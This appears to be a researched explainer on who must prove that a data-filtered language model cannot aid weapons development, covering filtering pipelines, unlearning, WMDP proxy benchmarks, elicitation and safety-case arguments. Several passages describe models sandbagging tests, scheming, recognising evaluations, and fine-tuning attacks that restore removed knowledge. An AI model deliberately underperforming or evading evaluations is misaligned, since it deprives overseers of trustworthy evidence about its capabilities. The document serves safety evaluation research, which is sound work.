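# Burden of proof for inability claims about data-filtered models in safety cases

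## What data filtering, safety cases and inability claims are

An inability claim is the claim that an AI model cannot do a dangerous thing, even when a stated adversary tries to make it. Developers of large language models make such claims about weapons and cyberattacks, usually when deciding whether to release a model. One basis for the claim is data filtering, in which the developer removes documents on the dangerous subject from the data before training, then argues that the model cannot pass on what it never learned. The argument is attractive because it does not depend on the model refusing requests. But failing to find a dangerous ability is weak evidence that the model lacks it unless testers searched hard.

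### Training, fine-tuning and weights

A language model is a very large set of numbers, called weights, which are adjusted during training. In pretraining, the developer has the model predict each next word in an enormous body of text and adjusts the weights to reduce its errors. Most of what a model can state about a subject such as virology comes from this stage. Fine-tuning continues the training on a far smaller set of chosen examples. Developers use it to turn a raw text predictor into a usable assistant, but anyone else with access to the weights can also fine-tune the model for their own purposes, at a small fraction of the cost of pretraining.

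The developer of a closed-weight model keeps the weights on its own servers, and users reach the model through a website or a programming interface. The developer can screen requests, ban users or withdraw the model. Some developers also offer fine-tuning through the interface, so outsiders can sometimes train closed models. If the weights are open, anyone can download the model, retrain it and run it unmonitored, and the developer cannot recall the copies.

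### Filtering the training data

*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) gives an unusually full public description of filtering training data to keep a model from gaining a dangerous capability. It was a joint project of EleutherAI (a non-profit that builds open models for research), the UK government's AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford. The team wanted models that didn't know the biology relevant to biological weapons.

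The filtering described in *Deep Ignorance*, EleutherAI's plain-language account of the work, began with a keyword list. A language model extracted characteristic terms from 24,453 scientific papers on worrying topics, and the final list held about 6,000 terms. A program then searched every training document for those terms. Documents with fewer than two of them, about 92 percent of the pretraining documents, stayed in without further review. This step took almost no computation.

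Keywords such as "pathogen" appear in hospital leaflets as well as in weapons research, so the second stage uses a classifier to check the flagged documents. The classifier is a small language model that the team trained on about 198,000 labelled documents. It estimates the probability that each flagged document is about the unwanted subject, and the developer removes those that score above a threshold. The classifier used less than 1 percent of the computing needed to train the main model.

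The developer then has to train a new model from scratch on the remaining data, which is the expensive step, because a model already trained on the removed documents can't be used. O'Brien and colleagues trained several models of 6.9 billion weights each, small by commercial standards, on 550 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). They also trained a comparison model with the same architecture, settings and amount of text, but on the full data. Because the filtered models differed from it only in their training data, the team could attribute a difference in scores to the filtering.

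"Filtered" covers a range of practices. For the main body of pretraining text, the team used only the keyword list and removed 8.4 percent of the documents, many of them presumably harmless. It used the classifier only for the last 50 billion tokens, and only in the milder of two recipes, where the classifier cut the share removed from 9.4 to 5.0 percent. The team deliberately erred towards removing too much, but a company whose customers want help with biology homework may prefer to remove less. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) assumes that the scale of pretraining data prevents a developer from removing weapons-relevant information completely.

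### How filtering differs from refusal training and unlearning

Most other safeguards inside a model are added after it has learned dangerous material. Refusal training, for example, fine-tunes a model to decline dangerous requests. The knowledge stays in the weights, and users keep finding jailbreaks, which are inputs that get the model to answer anyway.

In unlearning, the developer alters the weights of a finished model so that the model can no longer use what it learned about a subject. Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) did this in *The WMDP Benchmark* by training a model so that hazardous text pushed its internal activity in an abnormal direction, while harmless text produced much the same activity as before. Circuit breaking, a related technique, reroutes the activity that hazardous text would normally set off.

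Unlearning and data filtering both aim to produce a model that lacks certain knowledge. Li and colleagues preferred unlearning because users can put filtered-out knowledge back by fine-tuning, whereas a company with a closed model can apply unlearning after a customer's fine-tuning and before it serves the result. Developers can't do this once a model's weights are public. O'Brien and colleagues reported that a few hundred steps of fine-tuning or fewer had consistently undone existing unlearning techniques in open-weight models, while their filtered models withstood fine-tuning for far longer. They hypothesized that an attacker can uncover suppressed knowledge quickly but has to teach missing knowledge from scratch.

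Data filtering removes knowledge from a model's weights, but the model can still use information it is given. If a user pastes a relevant paper into the prompt, or connects the model to a search tool, a filtered model can work with that text almost as well as an otherwise identical unfiltered model. Showing that a model lacks certain knowledge is therefore not enough to support most inability claims, which usually require showing that the model cannot help with the task.

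### Safety cases

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a given use. The formal practice began in the British nuclear industry in 1965, according to Feakins and colleagues, and later spread to aerospace, cars and healthcare. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) traces its adoption to criticism of the traditional approach, in which safety meant obeying design rules. After a series of accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s, critics objected that these rules gave firms little reason to examine the safety of their systems as a whole. A safety case requires the firm to do that work and explain why its system is safe enough, and readers start from the assumption that it is not.

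Buhl and colleagues divide a safety case into scope, objectives, arguments and evidence. For a filtered model, the scope might be the public release of its weights. The objective would be to keep risk below a set limit, such as their example of a less than one in ten million chance per year of causing an event that kills 1,000 or more people. The argument would be that the model lacks the knowledge to give meaningful help, and the evidence would include records of the filtering and the results of tests and attacks.

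Buhl and colleagues concede that there is little empirical evidence on whether safety cases prevent accidents, though practitioners mostly consider them effective. Feakins and colleagues, who defend the method, warn against "paper safety", in which a safety case is used only to rubber-stamp a decision.

### The place of inability arguments

Much of the current vocabulary dates from March 2024, when Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Cases*, sorted the possible arguments for AI systems into four types:

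- **Inability:** the system could not cause a catastrophe in any realistic setting, even without restrictions.
- **Control:** it could not do so given the measures around it, such as monitoring.
- **Trustworthiness:** it could, but it reliably behaves as intended.
- **Deference:** credible AI advisers vouch for it.

They expected developers to move down this list as systems grew more powerful. Under their scheme, a developer who relies on refusal training is making a trustworthiness argument, and one who relies on filtering is making an inability argument. They classified unlearning as a control argument.

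Work published in 2026 has revised the scheme in several ways. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reviews 112 studies and merges inability and control into one family of "capability-limited" claims. One branch covers external limits that designers impose, such as cutting off network access. The other covers limits intrinsic to the model and includes the closest match for a filtered model, a "knowledge-limited" claim that the model cannot retrieve or infer information beyond its authorised or trained domain.

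The new scheme is tidier than the 2024 typology but less useful for separating a model that declines to answer from a model that has no answer. Lee and colleagues put both in the same class because they also count trained-in refusal as an intrinsic limit. In their example of an intrinsic argument, they claim that a system cannot cause serious harm "regardless of how it is modified or used" and cite refusal training as support. If the model is open-weight, the first fine-tuning run may undo that training.

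Feakins and colleagues have a different objection to the 2024 approach. They read it as justifying release by the developer's failure to find problems in the finished system. They argue that aircraft are safe to fly because engineers made careful decisions throughout development, not because the test planes stayed in the air. They want a safety case to cover a system's whole life, including pretraining. Data filtering fits that demand fairly well because it is a design decision and can leave records of what the filter removed and how often it missed. A reviewer can examine those records separately from any test of the finished model.

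The strongest criticism of inability arguments came from a review of a real safety case. In 2025 Google DeepMind published a safety case for Gemini 2.5 Pro, which concluded that the model was unable to cause severe harm by scheming, meaning covertly pursuing aims its developers did not intend. The case relied on tests of stealth and situational awareness (a model's grasp of its own circumstances). Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026), in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, judged that the tests moderately supported the narrow claim that the model did poorly on those tasks, but only weakly supported the claim that it lacked the abilities that matter in deployment. Evaluators had observed the model's behaviour, but the claim was that the model lacked an internal capability. DeepMind had also not ruled out sandbagging, in which a model deliberately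 underperforms on tests.

A second paper from Barrett and Bloomfield, *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026), went further and suggested that DeepMind's "inability case" was a control case, because it assumed DeepMind's own human oversight. A customer who acquires the model does not acquire that oversight. Similarly, if the safety of a filtered model depends on keeping the search tool off or screening fine-tuning requests, its developer is making a control argument, even if it is presented as an inability argument.

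Barrett and colleagues also expect that inability arguments will probably stop being viable for the most capable systems. They were considering general abilities such as stealth, parts of which developers are trying to build. Filtering targets a narrow body of knowledge that most customers never need, so developers may be able to argue inability for longer there. It is unclear how much longer, because a sufficiently capable model might work out or look up the filtered information.

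### Elicitation and proxy benchmarks

A model's default performance is how well it does when someone simply asks. Elicitation is any effort to get the best performance out of it, through prompts, tools, repeated attempts or further training, and the best result is its elicited performance. The elicitation gap is the difference between the two. Suppose a model answers 30 percent of a test correctly when an evaluator asks the questions plainly, and 48 percent after the evaluator fine-tunes it. The gap is 18 percentage points, and an inability claim has to rest on the 48 percent. In 2024, Clymer and colleagues required for such claims that a model fail its test tasks even after being fine-tuned to perform them.

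The test is usually indirect. Asking a model how to build a weapon would require evaluators to write down the correct answers, and publishing them would help people build one. Evaluators therefore use a proxy benchmark, which tests harmless but related knowledge. The standard public example is the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), which Li and colleagues released in 2024. It cost more than $200,000 to develop and has 4,157 four-choice questions on biology, chemistry and computer security. Specialists wrote questions about knowledge that is a precursor to, closely related to or a component of dangerous knowledge. At least two experts from different organisations checked each question, and the team removed sensitive and export-controlled material. The biology part, WMDP-Bio, has roughly 1,200 questions on subjects such as virology and the history of biological weapons.

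Li and colleagues wrote that a model with a low score probably lacks the knowledge needed to help with malicious use. A high score does not show that a model is dangerous, since the model may still be unable to combine the facts into a working sequence of steps. Inability claims rely on the inference from a low score, which is weaker than it looks.

One problem with WMDP-Bio is that its four-choice format lets a model score above chance without knowing any biology. Blind guessing gives 25 percent, but O'Brien and colleagues found that always picking the longest answer gives 46 percent. That is only a few points below their unfiltered model, which they stopped training when it reached about 50 percent. They responded with two stricter versions of the test. One keeps 868 questions, after discarding every question that three other models could answer from the options alone. The other has 1,076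 questions and scores each possible answer separately, so that the model cannot compare the options.

A second problem is that the filter and the test share a source. The team drew its keywords, and part of the classifier's training data, from a collection of papers that accompanies WMDP, and according to EleutherAI, the test questions come from the same literature. A low score is good evidence that the filter removed the biology covered in that literature. Concluding that it also removed more dangerous, closely related knowledge requires a further inference, which no multiple-choice test of the covered biology can confirm.

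### Three explanations for a low score

Suppose a filtered model scores 26 percent on a well-made version of WMDP-Bio. The knowledge may be absent, so an attacker would have to find the material and either train the model on it or supply it in the prompt. The knowledge may instead be present but suppressed, either because later safety training hid what the filter unexpectedly missed or because the model is sandbagging. In that case, a short round of fine-tuning might raise the score to that of the same model trained without filtering. Or the tester may not have tried hard enough, using one plain prompt per question with no worked examples or further training, and a more patient adversary would get a higher score within hours.

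## Stating the claim and deciding who must prove it

An evaluator can't decide how hard to search for a hidden capability until the developer has said exactly what the model supposedly cannot do. The claim "The model cannot help anyone build a biological weapon" is too vague to test. It doesn't specify an adversary, so nobody can say when enough attacks have failed. It also doesn't specify a level of help, so the developer could dismiss a successful attack as trivial.

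A testable version of the claim, with invented figures, might be that three people with undergraduate biology training, $20,000 and the published literature cannot use the model to score 60 percent on a named test of laboratory troubleshooting within two years of the weights' release. In this example, similar people score 40 percent with only a search engine. An evaluator could recruit such a team, provide the money and papers, and disprove the claim if the team scored 60 percent.

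### What the claim has to specify

The choice of adversary determines most of the evaluator's work. *FUSE* (2026), a framework for testing language models for dangerous capabilities, assumes an attacker who has general scientific literacy, no specialist training, no laboratory, and unlimited queries to a commercial interface. It explicitly excludes some threats, including attacks through tools and long-running autonomous agents. Results under these assumptions are useful to a company selling access to a closed model, but they provide very little evidence about what someone could do by downloading the weights and retraining them.

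*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* found no definition of "severe harm" in Google DeepMind's safety case for Gemini 2.5 Pro, though the case claimed that the model could not cause it. The reviewers had to define it themselves, as losses above $1 billion, 100 to 1,000 deaths, or thousands of casualties from one incident. They also couldn't tell whether "the model" meant the language model alone or included the memory, tools and software around it, or whether "internal deployment" meant a few research teams or all of Google, with its roughly 185,000 employees. They wanted the case to say what observation would make it invalid.

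The claim's time limit has a different effect for open and closed weights. A company with a closed model can retest it every six months and withdraw it if a new attack works. Copies of an open model remain available after any date in the claim, so a two-year claim about one is partly a forecast of which attack methods people will invent in that time. The developer still has to explain what happens after the two years end.

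### Three claims that are easy to confuse

Developers of filtered models can mean at least three things by "cannot":

- The model does not hold the knowledge (the knowledge claim).
- The adversary cannot give the model the capability within a stated cost (the cost claim).
- The model cannot help even when the adversary hands it the relevant documents (the documents claim).

Records of the filtering and low scores on closed-book questions support the knowledge claim. They don't establish the cost claim, because a model that lacks the knowledge may still learn it quickly. O'Brien and colleagues needed a separate experiment to test that, in which their filtered models resisted 10,000 steps of adversarial fine-tuning on about 300 million tokens. The result covers attackers who do that much fine-tuning or less.

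The claim about documents can be false even when the other two are true. The same filtered models scored at chance when the test hid the alternative answers, but did well when the prompt included a passage containing the answer.

However, the documents claim should be tested by comparing people who have the documents and the model with people who have only the documents. O'Brien and colleagues point out that an attacker who can connect a model to a search tool could also search without the model, which may then add little. A filtered model doesn't help much if it merely repeats a pasted paper, but it does if it spots the error in a failed protocol. Removing papers on pathogens from its training data may do little to prevent that kind of help.

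### The inability argument, premise by premise

Clymer and colleagues set out a standard inability argument with six premises. Because the argument assumes no restrictions on how the model is used, it includes the cost claim and the documents claim.

1. *A red team has identified the strategies that users, or the model itself, could pursue.* A red team is a group that plays the attacker. Filtering does nothing for this premise. The developer needs much the same list to decide what to remove, so if the red team overlooks a route to harm, the filter has probably left the relevant documents in.
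2. *A model that fails the chosen proxy tasks could not carry out those strategies.* Filtering doesn't support this either, and makes it harder to defend if the filter and the tasks draw on the same literature, as with WMDP-Bio.
3. *The model fails the tasks even after fine-tuning on them.* This is where filtering helps most, because an attacker has to teach the missing knowledge and not merely uncover it.
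4. *Fine-tuning reliably brings out the capability.* Clymer and colleagues list ways it can fail: the examples may show a strategy that doesn't suit the model, the training may go wrong, the data may be too scarce or too uniform, or an advanced model may resist. Filtering removes none of these problems. It also adds an ambiguity, because a filtered model that improves may have learned the skill from the tester's data. That matters for the knowledge claim. It doesn't matter for the cost claim if the adversary could get the same data.
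5. *The model will stay incapable as it learns, or as people modify it, during the deployment.* Filtering gives partial support. When O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned their models on harmless encyclopedia text, the filtered models gained no biothreat knowledge, whereas circuit breaking quickly stopped working. Ordinary customisation therefore seems unlikely to bring the capability back by accident. Deliberate retraining on the missing material still might.
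6. *The red team is competitive with real users at finding strategies for harm.* Filtering leaves the developer to prove this, and changes the skills required. Against a filtered model, collecting data and running training matter more than clever prompting, so a team of jailbreak specialists may be a poor stand-in for a serious attacker.

The sixth premise worried Clymer and colleagues most, because no red team will find the best software to wrap around a model for every task. They suggested that developers either show a safety margin large enough to allow for later improvements or keep the weights secure so that they can withdraw the model.

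### Breaking the claim into parts

A premise such as "the red team is competitive" is still too broad to check directly. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl et al., 2024) shows how to divide an inability claim until each part rests on something an outsider can inspect. Its example is a claim about cyberattacks, made for a model that is weak rather than data-filtered.

The template starts from the claim that the model poses no unacceptable cyber risk and splits that risk into conventional and novel attacks. It divides conventional attacks into risk models, each with an attacker, a method and a target. In the worked example, the model must not raise a "technical non-expert" to the level of a "cybersecurity apprentice" at finding and exploiting flaws in critical national infrastructure.

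Nobody can test that on a real power grid, so the developer substitutes exercises in which the model has to find a string of text hidden in a computer system. One set covers finding flaws and another covers exploiting them. The pass mark is based on how well each kind of attacker does without the model. The developer then chooses how to run the tests: the model working alone, the model with occasional human hints, or people working with the model. The lowest level of the argument consists of the scores and a claim that testers did not under-elicit the model, either because they made too little effort or because it was sandbagging.

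Each step needs its own defence. The parts of a split claim must cover the whole claim, and an exercise that stands in for a real attack must predict how that attack would go. Goemans and colleagues add "defeaters" to the argument, which are specific reasons a step might fail. For instance, evaluators may prefer tasks that the model does badly on, and a government may fine-tune the model more effectively than the evaluator because it has a private collection of software flaws. They leave some assumptions undefended, including that low effort and sandbagging are the only ways to under-elicit a model.

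The template by Goemans and colleagues lets developers concentrate on the "easiest" risk models, on the reasoning that a model too weak to enable a basic attack is unlikely to enable a harder one. This reasoning works poorly for filtered models, because filtering most hinders novices who only ask questions. A specialist who supplies their own papers and wants help with planning may lose very little. A safety case for a filtered model should therefore test the model with both kinds of user, even if the novices fail completely.

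The branch on novel attacks has a different weakness. Feakins and colleagues object that it offers evidence for a claim with no argument connecting the two. The evidence consists of plans to monitor for new attacks, revise the case and take the model offline. Developers cannot take an open-weight model offline, and Goemans and colleagues themselves say that monitoring may miss harm from downstream copies until it is too late.

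### Whether tests can set an upper limit

Barnett and Thiergart (2024) raise a more basic objection in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, arguing that tests only show the least a model can do. A success proves the capability, but a failure may mean that nobody has found the right method. GPT-4 Turbo exploited 5 percent of a common class of memory flaws on one security benchmark. When another team put better software around the same model, it exploited 71 percent on the first attempt and 100 percent with several attempts.

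An inability claim about misuse only has to establish a limit on what a named adversary can get out of the model, not an absolute limit. Barnett and Thiergart concede that evaluators of misuse need only consider what humans can elicit, but they add the hard condition that evaluators must be better than the attackers. Their earlier paper, *Declare and Justify* (2024), asks evaluators to be correctly confident of finding every route that malicious actors could find. A closed-weight developer has some advantages over attackers, such as access to versions of the model without refusal training, but once the weights are public, attackers start from essentially the same position.

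*When does capability elicitation bound risk?*, from the AI safety research group Redwood Research, turns the reply into a method. It separates two tasks that evaluators often conflate. One is human-bounding elicitation, which estimates the most that a human adversary could achieve by prompting a model, giving it tools or fine-tuning it. The red team stands in for the adversary, and the estimate is good if the team has more labour and skill than the adversary. For example, a hundred full-time contractors probably outnumber all the lone terrorists who might try, and are probably more skilled.

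Generalization-bounding elicitation estimates how badly the model itself might behave in deployment, where real inputs could trigger behaviour that the tests did not. The evaluator builds a pessimistic version of the model, for example by fine-tuning it to do its best at the dangerous task, and measures how that version performs. A larger red team is no substitute, because the model may treat tests differently from real use.

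Claims about filtered models mostly concern misuse, so they rely mainly on human-bounding elicitation, in which a red team's results bound what human attackers could get from the model. This assumes that the model will show the red team any capability it would show an attacker. Redwood Research thought that models at the time probably couldn't sandbag in a targeted way, but that assessment is out of date. A later Redwood post calls existing tests for covert capabilities weak, because models probably recognise them and could plausibly underperform on purpose.

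In *What Lies Beyond Perception*, Mahran (2026) formalises the problem by describing each model or evaluator in terms of the inputs it can tell apart. If a model can tell apart all the inputs that its evaluator can, it could in principle imitate a weaker model exactly, and no behavioural test would then separate the two, however hard the questions. Mahran concludes that a safety case based on behaviour alone has to assume the model's cooperation. He proves that a perfect imitation exists but does not show that a real model could compute it, and imperfect imitation may still be detectable.

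Filtering helps answer the objection that a model could deliberately underperform on tests, because the record of what went into its training data doesn't depend on how the model behaves. The record alone can't show that the model lacks a dangerous capability, because filters miss some material. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) also lists as unresolved whether dangerous capabilities can emerge from harmless documents that a filter correctly let through.

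Inability claims that are defined relative to an adversary can also become outdated. Redwood Research doubts that a developer could build a stand-in for "the entirety of the ML research community", whose methods keep improving after a release. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, as quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), similarly describes any one-time result as "a lower bound, rather than a ceiling", although OpenAI tries to approximate everything that its assumed adversary could extract. These positions are compatible if the inability claim states the date to which it applies.

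### Who has to prove it

The burden of proof determines who loses when the evidence is inconclusive, while the standard of proof determines how much evidence is enough. People who disagree about the standard often argue about the burden instead.

*Affirmative safety* (2024) puts the burden on developers, who would have to show that their activities keep certain risks below thresholds set by a regulator. It notes that manufacturers already carry this burden in high-risk industries with mature risk management. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) also puts the burden on developers, and adds that governments need enough in-house expertise to check what companies tell them.

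The case for putting the burden on the developer is stronger than usual for filtered models, because the developer holds nearly all the evidence: the original data, the record of removals and, if one exists, a matching model trained without filtering. When O'Brien and colleagues surveyed companies that had mentioned filtering, none had given precise details of what they removed, how much, or how they checked the result. A year later, *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* still found that model cards, the documents published with a model, often leave out the amount of data filtered. Outsiders can't use records they have never seen to prove that a model is dangerous. If the burden were on them, an evaluation that found nothing would count in the developer's favour, even if it was short and poorly funded.

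There are serious arguments on the other side. Nobody can prove that every attack will fail, so literally requiring proof would amount to a ban. Paying for red teams and a second training run would be hardest for universities and non-profits, including some of the most open publishers of filtering research. Holding back a safe and useful model also does harm, though that harm is harder to see than the harm from an accident.

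A further difficulty is that developers who must prove safety will choose the evidence for it. Barrett and colleagues warn of confirmation bias and conflicting incentives in safety cases that companies write about their own products. Companies have also failed to meet the burden of proof when they had it. In 2025, AI Lab Watch's *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* found that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic usually did not explain why their test results, which often looked strong, indicated safety.

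The impossibility argument applies only if the standard of proof is certainty. The cost argument is a reason to subsidise testing by small developers, since cheap models can be dangerous too. Self-serving evidence is the harder problem, and the obvious remedy is to have somebody argue the other side. Clymer and colleagues propose that independent experts write a "risk case" against each safety case, and that regulators fund them so that the risk case gets at least as much expert effort as the safety case. Feakins and colleagues reply that authorities such as the UK Ministry of Defence have considered and rejected risk cases, and that their inventor meant them to replace safety cases.

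A full trial may not be necessary. Barrett and colleagues wrote three counter-cases against DeepMind's argument with six part-time reviewers and about four person-months of work. That is little work compared with training a frontier model, and it leaves the burden of proof with the party that holds the records.

### How strong the proof must be

The usual rule is that worse outcomes require stronger proof. Clymer and colleagues give 0.1 percent as an example of an acceptable probability of catastrophe over a deployment, and want lower figures for more extreme harms. Aviation regulators apply the rule with a grid that plots the severity of an event against its likelihood. Barrett and colleagues also consider how many people or systems are exposed and whether anyone could step in. Stepping in is harder once a model's weights are open, so an open-weight model requires stronger proof than the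 same model behind an interface.

British safety law uses a different test, which requires the responsible party to reduce risk until further effort would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit. Feakins and colleagues recommend it for AI. Under this test, a developer that had filtered the data would have to explain why it hadn't also added any cheap second safeguard, even if the model already met a numerical limit.

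Neither approach justifies relaxing the standard for a filtered model. Filtering doesn't make a weapon less deadly, so it isn't a reason to accept a greater chance of being wrong. It can reduce the testing needed to meet the same standard, because a filtered model is less likely to have the capability.

Suppose, for illustration, that before testing, the chance that a dangerous capability is present is 50 percent for an unfiltered model and 10 percent for a filtered one. A test detects the capability 80 percent of the time when it is present and never gives a false positive. Among 1,000 unfiltered models, 500 have the capability and the test misses 100 of them. The 500 models without the capability also test negative, so the chance that a model with a negative result has the capability is 100/600, or about 17 percent. Among 1,000 filtered models, 100 have the capability and the test misses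 20 of them, so the chance is 20/920, or about 2 percent.

If *p* is the chance before testing that a model has the capability, and *s* is the share of real capabilities that the test finds, the chance after a negative result is *p*(1 − *s*) / (*p*(1 − *s*) + 1 − *p*). Suppose a regulator requires everyone to get this chance down to 5 percent or less. A test of the unfiltered model then has to find about 95 percent of real capabilities, while a test of the filtered model has to find only 53 percent.

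That advantage depends on the test detecting what the filter missed. If the developer built both from the same papers, the test may miss the same material as the filter. If the test detects such material only 30 percent of the time, it now misses 70 of the 100 dangerous filtered models, and the chance that a model is dangerous after a negative result is 70/970, or about 7 percent.

| Model and test | Chance before testing | Test finds a real capability | Chance after a negative result |
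|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 50% | 80% | 17% |
| Filtered | 10% | 80% | 2% |
| Filtered, test shares the filter's blind spot | 10% | 30% | 7% |

The filtered model now fails the 5 percent standard, and the test has barely lowered the figure from the 10 percent that the developer assumed at the start. If that assumption was also too optimistic and the starting figure should have been 30 percent, the result would be 23 percent, which is worse than the result for the tested unfiltered model.

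Real safety cases won't have such tidy inputs. Barrett and colleagues asked whether each piece of DeepMind's evidence was more likely if the claim were true than if it were false, but they left numerical estimates out of their main text, partly because the inputs were so subjective and the test results overlapped. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi note in *When Can We Conclude a Dangerous Capability is Absent?* that evaluators rarely produce statistically rigorous evidence of inability. The calculations are still useful for finding which assumption a safety case depends on.

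They also depend on which claim the developer is making. The drop from 50 to 10 percent is plausible for the knowledge claim. Filtering changes much less for the documents claim, so the starting figure might stay close to 50 percent, and the developer would again need a test that finds about 95 percent of real capabilities.

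## Testing whether the knowledge is absent or only suppressed

The 10 percent starting chance in the calculation above is only an assumption until someone checks what the filter did. An evaluator can do much of that checking before starting a full campaign of attacks. The developer's filtering records are the easiest evidence to obtain. Comparing the model with an unfiltered one takes far more resources but shows what the filtering changed. Short fine-tuning experiments can help distinguish absent knowledge from suppressed knowledge.

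### The filter's own record

Recall is the share of dangerous documents that a filter removes, and precision is the share of removed documents that are dangerous. *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) puts the *Deep Ignorance* classifier at 44 percent precision and 98 percent recall. Out of 1,000 dangerous documents, such a filter removes 980 and misses 20, and it also removes about 1,250 harmless ones.

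Low precision wastes useful text, but an inability claim depends on recall, which is harder to measure. A reviewer can estimate precision by reading a sample of the removed documents, but estimating recall requires finding dangerous documents in the far larger collection that the filter kept. Missing even a small amount can matter. When Shilov and colleagues trained small models on English and Spanish stories and tried to filter out the Spanish, the models' Spanish improved quickly once even a little Spanish text got past the filter.

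Developers may not have labelled documents to test a filter on. Chen, Tucker and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) had a language model write some for *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*. The harmful documents answered questions from WMDP, and the harmless ones answered ordinary chemistry and biology questions. The team scored its classifiers by F1, which combines precision and recall into a single score of at most 1. A large model prompted with a written description of harmful content scored highest, at 0.96, but was too expensive to run on the whole dataset. A much smaller model fine-tuned on labelled examples reached 0.94.

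The team then combined these two classifiers in a two-step filter. Models trained on the filtered data did slightly better on the dangerous questions than models trained on unfiltered data, even though the large model had scored very well at classifying synthetic documents. Chen and colleagues suspect this happened because real training documents differ from the synthetic ones.

Better labels would not fully close that gap. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, point out that classifiers look for text about a subject, whereas the developer wants to remove whatever text improves the ability. They cite GPT-2, an early OpenAI model trained on English web pages, which learned basic French from phrases scattered through those pages. *DETER* (2026) similarly notes that filtering is a proxy for what the model learns from the remaining text.

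The record should also state what replaced the removed text. If nothing did, the filtered model had less training and may fail a test of dangerous capabilities because it is less capable overall. Chen and colleagues drew on a larger pool so that the filtered and unfiltered datasets had the same number of examples. In an experiment on removing biology, Shilov and colleagues kept the number of training steps the same, so their filtered models trained more on other subjects and ended up better at them than the unfiltered model.

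### The unfiltered twin

Suppose a filtered model scores 31 percent on four-choice questions about weapons, where guessing gives 25 percent. The filter may have worked, or the model may have been too small to learn the subject from any data. An unfiltered twin, a model trained the same way but on the full data, helps separate these explanations. If the twin scores 60 percent, filtering probably accounts for most of the 29-point difference. If it scores 34 percent, filtering accounts for about 3 points, and the low score needs another explanation.

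The results from Chen and colleagues resemble the second case. They trained pairs of models from scratch, at an unspecified "medium" size, and tested them on WMDP. Filtering cut accuracy from 33.7 to 30.8 percent. They call this a 33 percent relative reduction because accuracy above chance fell from 8.7 points to 5.8. If the ±0.4 points they report for each score is a standard error, the relative reduction is uncertain by about 6 percentage points either way. The effect looks real, but anyone who had seen only the 30.8 percent would have greatly overestimated it.

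Two thirds of the above-chance performance remained after filtering, so this result would not support a claim that the knowledge is absent. Some of the remaining performance may come from clues in the answer options. If such clues gave each model 3 points, the filter would have removed about half of the performance that came from knowledge.

Filtering caused no significant drop in the models' general knowledge, science, prose or code. Mathematics results were noisier, improving at some filter settings and worsening at others. These checks matter because a filter that damaged the whole model would also lower its score on weapons questions. Chen and colleagues left fine-tuning attacks to future work, so their study doesn't show how easily an attacker could restore the lost knowledge.

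An unfiltered twin is a useful comparison only if the evaluator tries equally hard to elicit the knowledge from both models. Fine-tuning the filtered model but only prompting its twin would understate the filter's effect, and the reverse would exaggerate it. The twin must also score well above chance, or the test can't detect the filter's effect. Training several pairs would show how much scores vary between runs. Whoever trains a twin also has to protect its weights, because it is the dangerous model that filtering was meant to avoid.

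Research on unlearning uses the same comparison in reverse. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026) describes retraining a model without the unwanted data as the traditional gold standard, but computationally infeasible for modern language models. A developer who filters data has already trained such a model, but lacks the unfiltered one to compare it with.

### Removing medicine as a trial run

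Rathi and Radford compared filtered models with otherwise identical unfiltered ones at several sizes. They lacked the resources to train models large enough to show dangerous abilities, so they tried to remove medical knowledge while keeping knowledge of biology. Their models had 61 million to 1.8 billion weights and were trained on educational web pages. In early trials with more general web text, even the largest models did badly on the relevant tests, which would have left little for a filter to remove.

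The researchers compared filtering whole documents with filtering individual tokens. Document filtering discards any page that the classifier labels as medical. Token filtering keeps the page and targets only its medical words and phrases, in one of two ways. Under loss masking, the model still reads the medical words but is not trained to predict them. Token removal also replaces each medical word with a placeholder, so the model never sees it.

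Rathi and Radford labelled the tokens using a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal activity into features, many with a recognisable meaning. They selected 600 medical features. A token counted as medical if it strongly activated at least two of them, or if it activated one and stood next to a token already labelled medical. They then trained a small classifier to imitate these labels, which reached an F1 of 0.894 on web pages. They tried thresholds that removed between 3 and 50 percent of all tokens, on models with 521 million weights. For the same loss of medical ability, token filtering reduced biology ability less than document filtering did.

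They expressed the effect as a compute slowdown, which is the compute used to train the filtered model divided by the compute an unfiltered model would need to predict medical text equally well. For the largest models, the slowdown was about 30 times with document filtering and more than 7,000 times with token removal.

The larger figure, a 7,000-fold difference, is probably an extrapolation. In the kind of training used, compute grows roughly with the square of model size, so the largest model would have needed only about 900 times as much as the smallest. The figure also doesn't measure the compute needed for an attack, because an attacker can fine-tune the model on medical text alone without repeating its general training.

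The filtered 1.8-billion-parameter models scored around chance on two sets of medical exam questions, one Indian and one American. Their scores outside medicine and biology did not drop noticeably, while token filtering slightly lowered the biology scores. The researchers also asked the models common health questions and used another language model to grade the free-form answers. Models trained with token filtering scored about ten times worse for correctness than the unfiltered model, and one of their answers included the claim that "Bone cysts are a type of bacteria".

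Rathi and Radford fine-tuned each model on medical papers until it predicted such text as well as its unfiltered counterpart, using whichever learning rate got it there fastest. They compared the filtered models with one treated with RMU, the unlearning method that Li and colleagues introduced with WMDP. At 1.8 billion weights, the document-filtered model needed only 1.5 times as much text as the unlearned model, even though document filtering had slowed training 30-fold. The model trained with loss masking needed 3 times as much text as the unlearned model, and the one trained with token removal needed 13 times as much.

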